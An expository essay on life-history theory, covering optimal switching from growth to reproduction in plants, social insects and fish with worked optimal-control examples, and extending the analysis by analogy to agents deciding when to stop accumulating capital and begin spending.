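# Growth versus reproduction in life-history theory, and when competing agents would stop accumulating and start spending

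## Growing, reproducing and spending: the problem and its terms

Life-history theory is the part of evolutionary biology that deals with how long an organism grows, when it first breeds, how often it breeds and how long it lives. These traits, together with the number of offspring it has at each age, make up the organism's life history. Much of the theory concerns the trade-off between growth and reproduction. Energy from food or sunlight that goes into a bigger body can't also go into offspring, although a bigger body may produce more offspring later.

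The simplest case of the trade-off is an annual plant, such as the garden flower cosmos, which the mathematical biologist Yoh Iwasa (2023) uses as an example in *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes*. The seedling makes sugar by photosynthesis and can use it to grow either leaves and roots or flowers and seeds. Growing more leaves and roots lets the plant make more sugar later, while growing flowers and seeds does not. But the plant discards its leaves towards the end of the season, and only the seeds contribute to the next generation, so leaves matter only for the seeds they eventually help produce. To use invented numbers, if a gram of sugar makes a gram of leaf, and each gram of leaf makes a tenth of a gram of sugar a day, then a gram of new leaf with forty days left will make four grams of sugar, all of which could go into seeds. With five days left it will make only half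 a gram, so the plant would do better to put the original gram into seeds.

Plants inherit their schedules rather than calculating them. Different schedules produce different numbers of seeds, and after many generations the one that produces the most should be the most common. Iwasa uses this argument to justify treating the question as one of optimisation, so an organism's "best" schedule is only the one that leaves the most offspring.

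### Allocation and hazard

Allocation is the division of available resources between growth and reproduction at each moment. Wenk and Falster (2015), in *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants*, define the available resources as surplus energy, which is what remains after respiration and the replacement of lost tissue. A tree that only replaces last year's leaves has not grown in this sense. Reproduction includes much more than seeds. In the studies that Wenk and Falster collected, flowers, nectar, fruit and aborted ovules account for 15 to 99 percent of what plants allocate to reproduction.

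Write $u$ for the fraction of surplus that goes to reproduction. In a model by Johansson, Brännström and colleagues (2018), in *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation‐dependent fecundity and survival*, an organism of mass $m$ earns energy at a rate $E(m)$ and grows at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = (1-u)\,E(m).$$

Income in this model rises with mass to the power 3/4, so doubling mass raises income by only about 68 percent. Growth is fastest at $u = 0$, where there are no offspring, and stops at $u = 1$.

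An organism that waits may die before it breeds. The hazard rate, usually written $\mu$, is the chance of dying per unit of time for an individual that is still alive. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher borrowed the idea from life insurance in *Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, a chapter of a 1930 book. In his example, 88 percent of people reach the age of 20 and 80 percent reach 40, so 8 of every 88 people alive at 20 die in the next twenty years, a hazard of just under half a percent a year. For an agent with possessions, the same term covers the chance per unit of time of losing what it has accumulated.

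### Two ways of counting offspring

Let $l(a)$ be the chance of surviving to age $a$ and $m(a)$ the rate of producing offspring at that age. (This $m$ is fecundity, not mass; both uses are standard.) Lifetime reproductive success, or $R_0$, is the expected number of offspring over a whole life:

$$R_0 = \int_0^\infty l(a)\,m(a)\,da.$$

When a child has two parents, biologists either credit each parent with half the child, which is Fisher's convention, or count only mothers and daughters. Either way, a population with $R_0$ above 1 grows in the long run and one with $R_0$ below 1 shrinks.

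$R_0$ takes no account of when the offspring arrive. The population growth rate $r$ does: it is the rate at which a lineage with a given life history multiplies. The Euler–Lotka equation defines it. Leonhard Euler found a special case in 1760, and Alfred Lotka the general version in the early twentieth century:

$$1 = \int_0^\infty e^{-ra}\,l(a)\,m(a)\,da.$$

For an organism that breeds once, at age $a$, and then dies, the equation simplifies to $e^{-ra}R_0 = 1$, or $r = \ln R_0 / a$. In one imaginary kind of plant, half survive to age one and leave 4 offspring each. In another, a quarter survive to age two and leave 12 each.

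- Early breeder: $R_0 = 0.5 \times 4 = 2$, so $r = \ln 2 / 1 \approx 0.69$ a year.
- Late breeder: $R_0 = 0.25 \times 12 = 3$, so $r = \ln 3 / 2 \approx 0.55$ a year.

The late breeder has more offspring, but its lineage grows more slowly. After ten years of unchecked growth, the early breeder's lineage has increased 1,024-fold and the late breeder's 243-fold, because the early breeder's offspring are already breeding while the late breeder is still growing.

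Whether $r$ or $R_0$ determines which strategy spreads depends on what limits the population. Where there is room for everyone, the strategy with the higher $r$ wins. In a full field where crowding kills the same share of seedlings whatever their parentage, the one with the higher $R_0$ wins. If late breeders fill the field and just replace themselves, crowding must cut their $R_0$ from 3 to 1. The same crowding cuts an early breeder's $R_0$ from 2 to two thirds, so its line dies out. If early breeders fill the field, crowding halves everyone's success, and a late breeder spreads because its $R_0$ is still 1.5. This agrees with Vaupel, Missov and Metcalf (2013), who state in *Optimal Semelparity* that maximising $R_0$ is the right criterion when crowding acts on the establishment of offspring. They also caution that real populations, especially of species that breed once, may not be at equilibrium.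 A growing population favours earlier breeding, and a shrinking one favours later breeding.

Fisher read the Euler–Lotka equation as a problem in finance. In his comparison, birth is the loan of a life, each child is a repayment, and $r$ is the interest rate at which the present value of the expected repayments equals the loan. A child born in ten years is therefore worth less than one born now. In Australian figures from about 1911, $r$ for women was about 1.2 percent a year. Fisher calculated that a woman's expected future children, discounted at that rate, had the greatest value when she was between 18 and 19. Without discounting, the peak would have been at 16.

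Death discounts the future in the same way. If the hazard rate $\mu$ is constant, the chance of surviving to age $a$ is $e^{-\mu a}$, and the weight on an offspring produced at that age is $e^{-(r+\mu)a}$. The biological discount rate, the rate at which a reward loses value by coming later, is therefore the hazard rate $\mu$ plus the population's growth rate $r$, and it doesn't assume any preference for the present.

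### How often to breed, and how long to grow

Pacific salmon breed once and die, which biologists call semelparity, while oaks produce acorns year after year, which they call iteroparity. In 1954 the American ecologist LaMont Cole showed that iteroparity can seem to offer little advantage in theory. His version of the Euler–Lotka equation, reproduced in *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole* (Blomquist, 2007), uses only the age at first breeding, the number of offspring each time and the number of breeding episodes. If breeding starts at age one, a population whose members have $b$ offspring and then die multiplies by $b$ each year, while one whose members have $b$ offspring every year and never die multiplies by $b + 1$. Living forever therefore increases growth only as much as having one extra offspring a year would, which is a negligible gain for a plant with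 hundreds of seeds.

The formula gives this result because it assumes that every individual lives to its maximum age. *Life history consequences of natural selection* (Charnov and Schaffer, 1973) shows that the oddity mostly disappears once seedlings die at a higher rate than adults. If 1 seed in 100 survives its first year and 90 percent of established plants survive each year, a plant that breeds once needs 90 extra seeds, rather than one, to match a plant that lives on. Cole had also found that the comparison depends heavily on the age at maturity.

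How many times an organism breeds is separate from how long it grows. Most birds stop growing at full size and then breed for several seasons. Many fish keep growing after they first spawn, so the resources they acquire each year go partly to eggs and partly to the body. A bang-bang allocation puts everything into growth and then everything into reproduction, while a graded allocation divides resources between the two over some period. The switch date is when allocation moves from growth to reproduction. A bird's schedule is close to bang-bang even though the bird breeds repeatedly, which is easy to miss because plant ecologists often use "big bang" for species that flower once and die.

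The mathematics of allocation grew indirectly out of Cole's paper. Wenk and Falster trace models of energy allocation back to Cole, but the equation that Blomquist reproduces has no terms for the body or its growth. Cole also did not regard $r$ as a measure of fitness. On Blomquist's account, he thought that selection worked on whole populations and favoured stable numbers, and theorists of the 1960s who explained traits by their advantage to the individual adopted his equations without his purpose. In 1970, Madhav Gadgil and William Bossert numerically computed the best schedules for organisms with a handful of age classes. A year later, Dan Cohen's *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited* worked out how a plant with a limited season should divide its photosynthetic products, and found a single switch from all growth to all seed. Models like these belong to optimal control, a branch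 of mathematics used to find the best schedule over time rather than the best single number, as in ordinary calculus. Other theorists soon extended the approach to organisms with no fixed end to their lives and to cases where a mixture of growth and reproduction does better than a single switch.

### From bodies to capital

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares the growth of an organism with that of an economy. The organism's mass grows by its energy production minus what it puts into reproduction. The economy's capital grows by its output minus consumption and wear and tear. The best schedule must satisfy the same equation in both cases, with capital in place of body mass.

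The same substitution works for any agent that can either reinvest its resources or use them up, such as a person, a foundation, a company or a state. For example, a foundation whose trustees care about live music can leave its endowment invested or pay for concerts. The concerts are a terminal value, meaning that the trustees want them for their own sake. Paying for them is terminal spending if it brings the foundation no further resources or descendants. A concert that attracts donors is partly an investment, and the accountant's salary is upkeep.

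| Organism | Agent |
|---|---|
| Body: leaves, roots, muscle | Capital, or any stock that yields an income |
| Surplus energy after respiration and tissue replacement | Income after upkeep and wear |
| Growth | Reinvestment |
| Reproduction | Terminal spending |
| Death | Loss of the stock through ruin, theft or conquest |
| End of the season | Last date at which spending can achieve anything |
| Switch date: first flowering or breeding | Switch date: from accumulating to spending |
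| Population growth, which dilutes late offspring | Rise in the standard that spending has to meet, such as inflation |
| Lifetime reproductive success | Expected total of terminal value achieved |

The row on population growth is the weakest. Early offspring are worth more in a growing population because they go on to reproduce, whereas a concert does not produce more concerts. An agent's discount rate must therefore come from somewhere else, and Tannira and Bettencourt list the possible sources: the risk of never collecting the reward, a change in the standard that gives the reward its value, and impatience. Economists commonly model impatience as a fixed preference. Impatience is unnecessary in life-history theory, where mortality and population growth account for the whole discount rate.

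The comparison with organisms therefore applies only to agents whose goals can be met later just as well as now. The trustees must value a concert in fifty years as highly as one tonight, apart from the risk that the money disappears in the meantime. Many goals are more urgent. If the trustees want to save a choir from closing this winter, a larger endowment in fifty years won't help, so they should spend now. The comparison also excludes very poor agents because, as Tannira and Bettencourt show, an agent near subsistence can barely save, however patient it is.

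An agent with a surplus and goals that can wait should first ask when to switch from accumulating to spending, a problem similar to finding the best time for a plant to switch from growing to reproducing. The answer depends on how fast the stock still grows, how likely the agent is to lose it, and whether there is a horizon, a time after which further growth or spending is impossible or worthless.

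The second question is whether an agent with competitors can switch from accumulating to spending without losing out to them. A plant that stops making leaves while its neighbour keeps growing may end the season in the shade, with less sugar than it would have made in full light. An agent that spends while its rivals reinvest may similarly become too small to keep what it has left. Tannira and Bettencourt model a single agent, and they note that models in all the fields they compare seldom include competition or conflict explicitly. The best time for a lone agent to switch could therefore be too early for an agent with rivals. If its goals can wait, an agent with rivals could accumulate as hard as any of them and spend only after the competition is over. That plan works only if the competition does end and the agent still has its stock when it does.

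## A season with a known end: why one abrupt switch is best

The simplest version of the switching problem has a single agent with no rivals, no risk of losing its stock, and a known last date. An annual plant killed by a frost that comes on the same date every year is roughly in this position. The proof that Cohen's single switch is best for such a plant starts at the end of the season and works backwards. The same method applies when leaves decay, plants die early or large plants shade themselves.

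### Cohen's model

Let $x_1$ be the mass of the plant's body and $x_2$ the mass of its seeds. The body makes new material at a rate $kx_1$, so a body twice as large makes twice as much. A fraction $u$ of the new material goes to the body and the rest goes to seed:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = u\,k\,x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = (1-u)\,k\,x_1.$$

(Most work on this problem uses $u$ for the share that goes to growth, as here. In the previous section $u$ was the share that goes to reproduction.)

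The plant starts with a small body and no seeds. It can set $u$ anywhere between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. The best schedule gives the largest $x_2$ at time $T$, when the season ends. In Cohen's notation, $k = RL$, where $R$ is the net photosynthesis per gram of leaf and $L$ is the share of the body that is leaf. If each gram of leaf makes 0.2 grams of material a day and half the body is leaf, then $k$ is 0.1 per day.

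### Working backwards from the frost

The problem is hard because material put into leaves today changes how much the plant can make on every later day. Pontryagin's maximum principle, which the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed in the 1950s, deals with this by replacing the choice of a whole schedule with a separate choice at each moment.

The principle assigns a costate to each kind of material. The costate is the amount by which the final result would rise if there were one more unit of that material at that moment. Lenhart and Workman (2007), in *Optimal Control Applied to Biological Models*, give the example of a fishery, where the costate is the extra profit from adding one fish to the stock. Economists call the costate the shadow price.

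For the plant, the unit of value is a gram of seed at the end of the season. Let $\lambda_1$ be the value of one more gram of body and $\lambda_2$ the value of one more gram of seed. Multiplying each growth rate by its price and adding the results gives the Hamiltonian, which is the value of everything the plant is making at that moment:

$$H = \lambda_1\,u\,k\,x_1 + \lambda_2\,(1-u)\,k\,x_1.$$

The best $u$ at each moment is the one that makes $H$ as large as possible. The prices obey

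$$\frac{d\lambda_1}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_1} = -k\left[u\lambda_1 + (1-u)\lambda_2\right], \qquad \frac{d\lambda_2}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_2} = 0.$$

At time $T$ a gram of seed is worth one gram of seed and a gram of leaf is worth nothing, so $\lambda_2(T) = 1$ and $\lambda_1(T) = 0$. The rest follows in a few steps:

1. The value of seed never changes, so $\lambda_2 = 1$ all season and the Hamiltonian simplifies to $H = k x_1\left[1 + u(\lambda_1 - 1)\right]$.
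2. This is a straight line in $u$, so its highest point is at one end. If a gram of leaf is worth more than a gram of seed ($\lambda_1 > 1$), the best $u$ is 1. If it is worth less, the best $u$ is 0.
3. At the end of the season leaf is worth nothing, so the plant should be making only seed. While it does so, $d\lambda_1/dt = -k$, and therefore $\lambda_1 = k(T-t)$. This is just the seed that one extra gram of leaf would produce: $k$ grams a day for the remaining $T-t$ days.
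4. Going back in time from $T$, this value rises from zero and reaches 1, the value of a gram of seed, at $t_s = T - 1/k$.
5. Before $t_s$ the plant should make only leaf. Leaf now produces more leaf, so its value is $\lambda_1 = e^{k(t_s - t)}$, which keeps rising as we go further back. It never returns to 1, so there is only one switch.

A mixture could be best only if $\lambda_1$ stayed at exactly 1 for some time. But when $\lambda_1 = 1$, it is falling at rate $k$ whatever $u$ is, so it equals 1 only for an instant. The best allocation is therefore bang-bang. If the season is shorter than $1/k$, leaf is never worth more than seed, and the plant should make seed from the start.

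Linear programming also shows why mixing growth and reproduction does worse. Barnes, in *Mathematical Programming for Ecological Optimization Problems*, divides a season into short steps and treats the amounts going to body and to seed in each step as separate unknowns. All the equations are then linear, and a linear problem of this kind has a best solution at a corner of the permitted region, where one of the two amounts in each step is zero.

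### A hundred-day season

Suppose $k = 0.1$ per day, the season lasts 100 days and the plant starts with one unit of body. If it switches on day $t_s$, it has $e^{0.1 t_s}$ units of body by then, each of which makes 0.1 units of seed a day until the frost.

| Schedule | Body at the switch | Seed on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on day 50 | 148 | 742 |
| Switch on day 80 | 2,981 | 5,960 |
| Switch on day 85 | 4,915 | 7,370 |
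| Switch on day 90 | 8,103 | 8,103 |
| Switch on day 95 | 13,360 | 6,680 |
| Even split all season | no switch | 147 |

The best date is day 90, as the formula predicts. The plant makes no seed for the first nine tenths of its life, and over the last ten days each unit of body makes one unit of seed. In a 200-day season, it should still leave only the last ten days for seed and use the extra hundred for growth. The seedling's size doesn't affect the date, because a seedling twice as large makes twice as much seed on every schedule.

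The even split does badly because it halves the growth rate, and the loss compounds. A unit of material put into leaf on day 0 yields $e^9$, or about 8,103, units of seed by the end of the season, while the same material put directly into seed yields only one. The yield from a unit put into leaf falls to about 90 units on day 45 and 2.7 on day 80. Even a small early investment in seed reduces the total. If the plant puts 1 percent of its material into seed from the start and then switches fully on day 90, it gets about 75 units of early seed but makes about 697 fewer units in the last ten days.

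Switching late is not always safer. A plant that switches five days too early loses about 730 units of seed, while one that switches five days too late loses about 1,420, and one that switches ten days too late produces no seed at all. This difference matters when the date of the frost varies from year to year.

In this model, faster growth always delays the switch. If $k$ doubles to 0.2, the switch moves from day 90 to day 95, because a new leaf takes five days rather than ten to produce as much as the plant used to build it.

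### When the stock can be spent at the end

So far the leaves have been worthless once the frost arrives. Cohen's full formula also covers plants that move some of the material in their leaves into their seeds at the end:

$$t_s = T + \frac{r}{R} - \frac{1}{RL},$$

where $r$ is the fraction of leaf weight that the plant reuses. With $R = 0.2$ and $L = 0.5$, reusing 30 percent of the leaf weight delays the switch by a day and a half. A gram of body is now worth 0.15 grams of seed at the end instead of zero, so leaf remains the better investment for slightly longer.

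Suppose, as an extreme case, that the plant could turn its whole body into seed, gram for gram, on the last day. It should then make no seed until that day. In the hundred-day example, it would end with about 22,000 units, 2.7 times as many as before.

An agent can spend an endowment much more easily than a plant can turn a leaf into a seed. If a foundation can usefully spend all its money on the last possible date, then by Cohen's reasoning it should wait until then. It should start earlier only if spending takes time, for example because the available musicians can play only so many concerts a month. The length of the spending period therefore depends on how quickly the agent can convert its stock into what it wants.

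A similar result holds when the stock is valuable in itself. *Optimality in cellular storage via the Pontryagin Maximum Principle* (Waldherr and Lindhorst, 2017) models a cell that can make either enzymes, which speed up its metabolism, or storage compounds, which do not. Both count as biomass, and the goal is to maximize total biomass added up over the whole period. If nutrients don't run out and the cell can add mass at least as fast by making enzymes as by making storage, it should never switch to storage. If storage is sufficiently faster to make, the cell should switch once from enzymes to storage, unless the period is very short, in which case it should make storage from the start.

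### Loss, death and shade

Real plants lose leaves to insects and old age, and some die before the frost. Lindh, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Constrained growth flips the direction of optimal phenological responses among annual plants*, include a constant hazard rate $m$ for the whole plant, while counting any seed it made before it died. If growth is otherwise exponential, the best date is

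$$t_s = T - \frac{1}{m}\ln\left(\frac{k}{k-m}\right).$$

The same formula applies if plants survive but lose a fraction $m$ of their body each day and keep all their seed. In both cases, the seed that a new leaf can be expected to produce shrinks by the same factor. In the hundred-day example, a loss of 2 percent a day moves the switch only from day 90 to about day 89, although the expected yield falls from 8,103 to about 1,220. At 5 percent a day the switch comes on day 86 and the yield is about 74. Losses over the season devastate the total, but the switch date depends only on what a leaf made near the end can still earn. (If $m$ is as large as $k$, growth can't pay at all and the plant should make seed immediately.)

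Shade has a much larger effect on the date. As a plant grows, its upper leaves shade its lower ones and it needs more stem to hold up its leaves, so each extra gram of body adds less to production than the one before. A body of mass $x_1$ makes new material at rate $F(x_1)$, and one more gram would add $F'(x_1)$ to that rate. Lindh and colleagues prove that a single abrupt switch is still best if $F$ is positive, $F'$ never increases with size and the hazard rate is constant.

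Their proof again goes backwards from the frost. A gram of seed made at time $t$ now counts for $e^{-mt}$, the chance that the plant has survived to make it. Near the end leaf is worth less than this, so the plant makes only seed and its body stays the same size. The value of an extra gram of leaf is then $F'(x_1)$ times the chance of being alive, added up over the rest of the season. Going back in time, the values of leaf and seed become equal when

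$$F'(x_1(t_s)) = \frac{m}{1 - e^{-m(T - t_s)}}.$$

The right-hand side is greater than $m$. Before this date the plant was smaller, so $F'$ was at least as large and also greater than $m$. Further back in time, the value of leaf therefore rises at rate $F'$, faster than the value of seed, which rises at rate $m$. The two values can't become equal again, so there is no second switch. A plant should flower immediately if $F'$ at its starting size is no more than $m/(1-e^{-mT})$, or $1/T$ when there is no mortality.

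With no mortality, the switching condition becomes $F'(x_1)(T - t_s) = 1$. The plant should stop growing when one more gram of leaf would make exactly one gram of seed by the frost. The decision depends on the return on the next gram, which may be far below the average return on the whole body. Likewise, an investor may no longer gain by adding to a fund, even if its average returns are excellent.

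Lindh and colleagues use two models of slowing growth. One is the logistic curve, $F(x_1) = kx_1(1 - x_1/x_{\max})$, where growth stops at a maximum size $x_{\max}$. In the other, from West, Brown and Enquist's work on metabolism, energy intake rises with mass to the power 3/4. The table applies the logistic curve to the hundred-day example with a maximum size of 1,000 units and no mortality.

| Growth rate $k$ per day | Switch without shade | Switch with shade | Body at the shaded switch |
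|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | day 50 | day 50 | 3 |
| 0.05 | day 80 | day 78 | 47 |
| 0.10 | day 90 | day 63 | 363 |
| 0.20 | day 95 | day 34 | 462 |

At $k = 0.1$, a shaded plant that switches on day 63 makes about 845 units of seed. If it waited until day 90, the best date without shade, it would make only about 98. By then its body would be almost at its maximum size and producing very little.

The table also shows the main finding of Lindh and colleagues, that faster growth can bring flowering forward. While the plant is small, shade has almost no effect on it, and faster growth is a reason to wait. Once growth is fast enough for the plant to get close to its maximum size well before the frost, growing faster still mainly gets it there sooner. It then has little to gain from further growth and should spend the rest of the season making seed. It flowers earlier than a slower-growing plant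 would, but still at a larger size. In the 3/4-power model, the best flowering date also gets later and then earlier as growth speeds up.

This makes the theory harder to test with flowering dates alone. Lindh and colleagues discuss a grassland experiment in which extra carbon dioxide made annual forbs (broad-leaved, non-woody plants) flower earlier and grasses flower later. Their model predicts this if carbon dioxide speeds up growth and the forbs are closer to their maximum size. But carbon dioxide may also lengthen the season. In the model, a later frost always delays the best flowering date, with or without shade, so a longer season would explain only the grasses' response. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to measure growth curves and season length as well as flowering dates.

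The final period of pure seed production holds under a wider range of assumptions than the abrupt switch before it. *Optimal allocation of two resources in annual plants* (McMorris and Ledder, 2025) models a plant that needs both carbon and nitrogen for its shoots and roots but only carbon for its fruit. The best schedule includes a period when shoots and fruit grow together, but it still ends with fruit alone because new shoots and roots lose all their value as the end of the season approaches.

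### Workers first, then queens and males

Many wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees live in colonies that last a single season. A queen founds the nest in spring and raises workers, which collect food but usually leave no offspring. Later the colony raises young queens and males, together called sexuals. The workers die in autumn, and only the young queens survive to found new nests. In 1976 Macevicz and Oster modelled such a colony in almost the same way that Cohen had modelled a plant, with workers in place of leaves and sexuals in place of seeds.

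The lecture notes *Elements of Optimal Control Theory* give a version with $w$ workers and $q$ sexuals:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = b\,u\,w - \mu w, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = c\,(1-u)\,w.$$

Here $u$ is the share of effort that goes to raising workers, $\mu$ is their death rate, and $b$ and $c$ are the rates at which a worker can raise new workers and new sexuals. The founding queen counts as the first worker because she collects food herself. The colony's success is the number of sexuals at time $T$, and the Hamiltonian is again a straight line in $u$. Near the end of the season, a worker is worth the number of sexuals it can expect to raise before it dies or the season ends:

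$$\lambda_w = \frac{c}{\mu}\left(1 - e^{-\mu(T-t)}\right).$$

The colony should switch when the $b$ workers it could raise are worth the same as the $c$ sexuals it could raise instead, so that $b\lambda_w = c$. This gives

$$t_s = T + \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\left(1 - \frac{\mu}{b}\right),$$

which is the formula for a plant with mortality, with $b$ in place of $k$ and $\mu$ in place of $m$. The rate $c$ has dropped out. If queens take twice as much food to raise, the colony ends up with half as many, but the best switch date is the same, because the extra cost applies equally to queens raised now and queens raised later. By the same argument, a foundation shouldn't change its date because concerts are expensive, although it might if it expected their price to change.

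Poitrineau, Mitesser and Poethke (2009), in *Workers, sexuals, or both?*, get the same kind of result without Pontryagin's principle. They compare one unit of food put into sexuals with one unit put into workers, and find the date at which the two lead to equal numbers of sexuals alive at the end of the season. Their version includes deaths among sexuals, at a rate $\mu_s$, as well as among workers, at a rate $\mu_w$. With $c$ now standing for the rate at which a worker raises either kind of offspring, the switch is at

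$$t_s = T - \frac{1}{\mu_w - \mu_s}\ln\left(\frac{c}{c - \mu_w + \mu_s}\right).$$

Death rates affect the best date only through the difference between the workers' rate and the sexuals' rate. If the two rates are equal, the best date is $T - 1/c$, exactly as in Cohen's model with no deaths. In one of their examples, the season lasts 200 days, $c$ is 0.035, and the daily death rates are 0.015 for workers and 0.01 for sexuals, so the switch comes on about day 169. If sexuals never died, it would come on about day 163. Deaths among sexuals delay the switch because sexuals raised early have to survive for longer.

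Poitrineau and colleagues also write that lower worker mortality and higher worker productivity make the switch earlier, but their equation implies the opposite. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007), which uses a day-by-day version of the model, likewise finds that the switch comes later when workers survive better or work more efficiently. Workers that live longer or produce more contribute more to the colony, so it is worth raising them until nearer the end of the season.

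For the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum* near Würzburg in Germany, the day-by-day study assumes 50 days of foraging, a 95 percent chance that a worker survives each day, and 0.15 offspring per worker per day. With these values, it predicts a switch about eight foraging days before the end and about 40 sexuals per colony, which is typical of nests there. This match doesn't confirm the abrupt switch, because these colonies raise workers and sexuals together for part of the season.

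Crowding may be one reason. Poitrineau and colleagues show that if each worker becomes less productive as the colony grows, and workers keep dying, a colony with enough time should grow to its best size, then raise just enough workers to replace the dead and put the rest of its food into sexuals. The proof by Lindh and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because a plant in their model may die but never has to replace lost leaves. Near the end of the season, even the crowded colony does best to stop replacing workers and raise only sexuals.

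## No fixed end: growth rate against the risk of death

A tree, a fish or a foundation may die or fail at any time, but it usually has no known final date, such as a first frost, to work backwards from. With a constant hazard rate of 5 percent a year, an animal can expect to live another 20 years. If it survives the next ten, it can still expect another 20, and only its size has changed. The best schedule is therefore to switch from growth to reproduction at a certain size, at whatever age the animal reaches it.

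### The stopping rule

Suppose an animal doesn't breed before age $\alpha$, and from then on produces offspring at a constant rate $m(\alpha)$. Waiting longer raises $m(\alpha)$ because a larger animal can lay more eggs. With a constant hazard rate $\mu$, the Euler–Lotka equation becomes

$$1 = \frac{m(\alpha)\,e^{-(r+\mu)\alpha}}{r+\mu}.$$

The best $\alpha$ is the one that gives the highest population growth rate $r$. Taking logarithms gives

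$$\ln m(\alpha) - (r+\mu)\alpha - \ln(r+\mu) = 0.$$

At the highest possible $r$, a small change in $\alpha$ leaves $r$ the same. We can therefore differentiate with respect to $\alpha$ while holding $r$ fixed, which gives the stopping rule:

$$\frac{m'(\alpha)}{m(\alpha)} = r + \mu.$$

The left-hand side is the proportional gain in fecundity from waiting, and the right-hand side is the discount rate. If the hazard rate is 5 percent a year and the population grows by 3 percent a year, an animal should keep growing if another year of growth would raise its egg production by more than about 8 percent.

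Vaupel and colleagues derive the same condition for organisms that breed once and die. They note that in a stationary population, cutting every plant's seed production by the same proportion does not change the best size at which to flower, because it does not change the proportional gain from waiting.

Tannira and Bettencourt show that when juveniles and adults face different hazard rates, $\mu$ should be the juvenile rate, because that is the risk an animal takes by waiting. It will face the adult rate no matter when it starts to breed. If larger adults also live longer, waiting has a second benefit. In a stationary population, the rule then becomes $m'/m + e'/e = \mu$, where $e$ is life expectancy at maturity, and the best size is larger.

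The rule can also give the best size directly. Let $w$ be body mass and $P(w)$ the surplus energy that a body of that mass produces. Before maturity all of this goes to growth, so $dw/dt = P(w)$. After maturity it all goes to eggs, so fecundity is proportional to $P(w)$. The proportional gain from waiting is then $P'(w)\,(dw/dt)/P(w)$, which is just $P'(w)$, and the animal should stop growing at the size $w^*$ where

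$$P'(w^*) = r + \mu.$$

An extra gram of body produces $P'(w)$ extra grams of eggs a year for as long as the animal lives. With discounting, these are worth $P'(w)/(r+\mu)$ grams of eggs now, and at $w^*$ this equals the one gram of eggs the animal could have made instead. The condition Lindh and colleagues found for an annual plant becomes the same rule if the frost never comes. The switch is again abrupt if each gram put into reproduction yields the same number of offspring; diminishing returns would make it gradual.

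### A worked example

Suppose food intake rises with mass to the power 3/4 and the cost of upkeep rises in proportion to mass:

$$P(w) = a\,w^{3/4} - b\,w.$$

Then $P'(w) = \tfrac{3}{4}a\,w^{-1/4} - b$, and the best adult size is

$$w^* = \left[\frac{3a}{4(b + r + \mu)}\right]^4.$$

The table uses $a = 1$, $b = 0.1$ and $r = 0$, with time in years and a newborn of mass 1. Lifetime output is the expected mass of eggs per newborn.

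| Hazard rate $\mu$ | Adult size | Age at maturity | Chance of surviving to maturity | Lifetime output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,526 | 35.0 | 50% | 2,272 |
| 0.05 | 625 | 23.5 | 31% | 386 |
| 0.10 | 198 | 14.6 | 23% | 77 |
| 0.20 | 39 | 7.3 | 23% | 14 |

Doubling the hazard rate from 0.05 to 0.10 cuts the best adult size by about two thirds, from 625 to 198. An animal that grew to 625 at the higher rate would produce about 60 units of eggs instead of 77, and one that stopped at 198 at the lower rate would produce 318 instead of 386.

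Even with no risk of death, the animal should stop growing at about 3,164 units, where it has the most food left after upkeep. It could grow to 10,000 units, but upkeep would then use all its food and leave none for eggs.

### When population growth matters

In the formula for adult size, the population growth rate $r$ and the hazard rate $\mu$ have the same effect. An animal with a hazard rate of 0.05 in a population growing by 5 percent a year should stop growing at size 198, as should one with a hazard rate of 0.10 in a stationary population. Offspring born later count for less in a growing population because they make up a smaller share of it.

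Maximising lifetime reproductive success, $R_0$, leaves out this part of the discount. Breck, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of reaction norms yields insights on classical fitness functions*, work out the difference for fish that breed once and die. For these fish $r\alpha = \ln R_0$, and at the age that gives the highest $r$,

$$\frac{R_0'(\alpha)}{R_0(\alpha)} = r.$$

If $r$ is positive, $R_0$ is still rising at that age, so the age that maximises $R_0$ is later. In a shrinking population it is earlier, and when $r = 0$ the two ages are the same.

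Maximising $R_0$ can favour much later maturity than maximising $r$. Using estimates for Chinook salmon in Lake Michigan, Breck and colleagues calculated that a female should mature 3.1 years after fertilisation, at 739 mm, to maximise $R_0$, but after 1.8 years, at 472 mm, to maximise $r$. The difference is this large because the estimates imply a population that could grow fast, with each female leaving more than five daughters. In records from 1991 to 2008, the average age at which females matured was between 2.4 and 3.0 years in most years, a range that is mostly closer to the $R_0$ prediction.

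The salmon's average weight at maturity varied more than their age, from about 5 to 8 kg, and was higher when they had more prey. This also fits $R_0$, since in the worked example, doubling $a$, the food intake at a given size, makes the best adult size sixteen times as large but raises the age at maturity only from 23.5 to about 26 years.

Breck and colleagues also compare wild salmon with hatchery fish. About 81 percent of hatchery eggs survive until the young fish are ready to leave the river, compared with about 1 percent in the wild. If salmon maximised $r$, this higher survival should bring maturity forward to 0.89 years, yet hatchery fish mature at about the same age as wild ones. The comparison is weaker evidence, because hatchery fish may have inherited a maturation schedule that evolved in rivers.

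### One rule for breeding, saving and retiring

Tannira and Bettencourt generalise the stopping rule to any reward that grows while an agent waits for it. The agent should wait while the reward's proportional growth rate, $\gamma_R$, is greater than the discount rate, $\gamma_G$, and take the reward when $\gamma_R$ has fallen to $\gamma_G$.

For maturation, the reward is fecundity. An economy should build up capital until the return on one more unit, after wear and tear, equals the discount rate. If a reward grows from zero by a fixed amount each year, its proportional growth rate after $\tau$ years is $1/\tau$, so with a discount rate of 5 percent the best time to collect it is after 20 years.

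Tannira and Bettencourt also apply the rule to retirement. They treat the wage as a reward that rises quickly in early adulthood and then levels off, and use the risk of death as the discount rate. They calculate a best retirement age between 62 and 67, which is close to actual ages in the United States and is later for people with more education. However, this result requires a risk of death of about 0.7 percent a year at age 65, while standard life tables give about 1 to 1.6 percent. The example illustrates the rule but is not strong evidence that people follow it.

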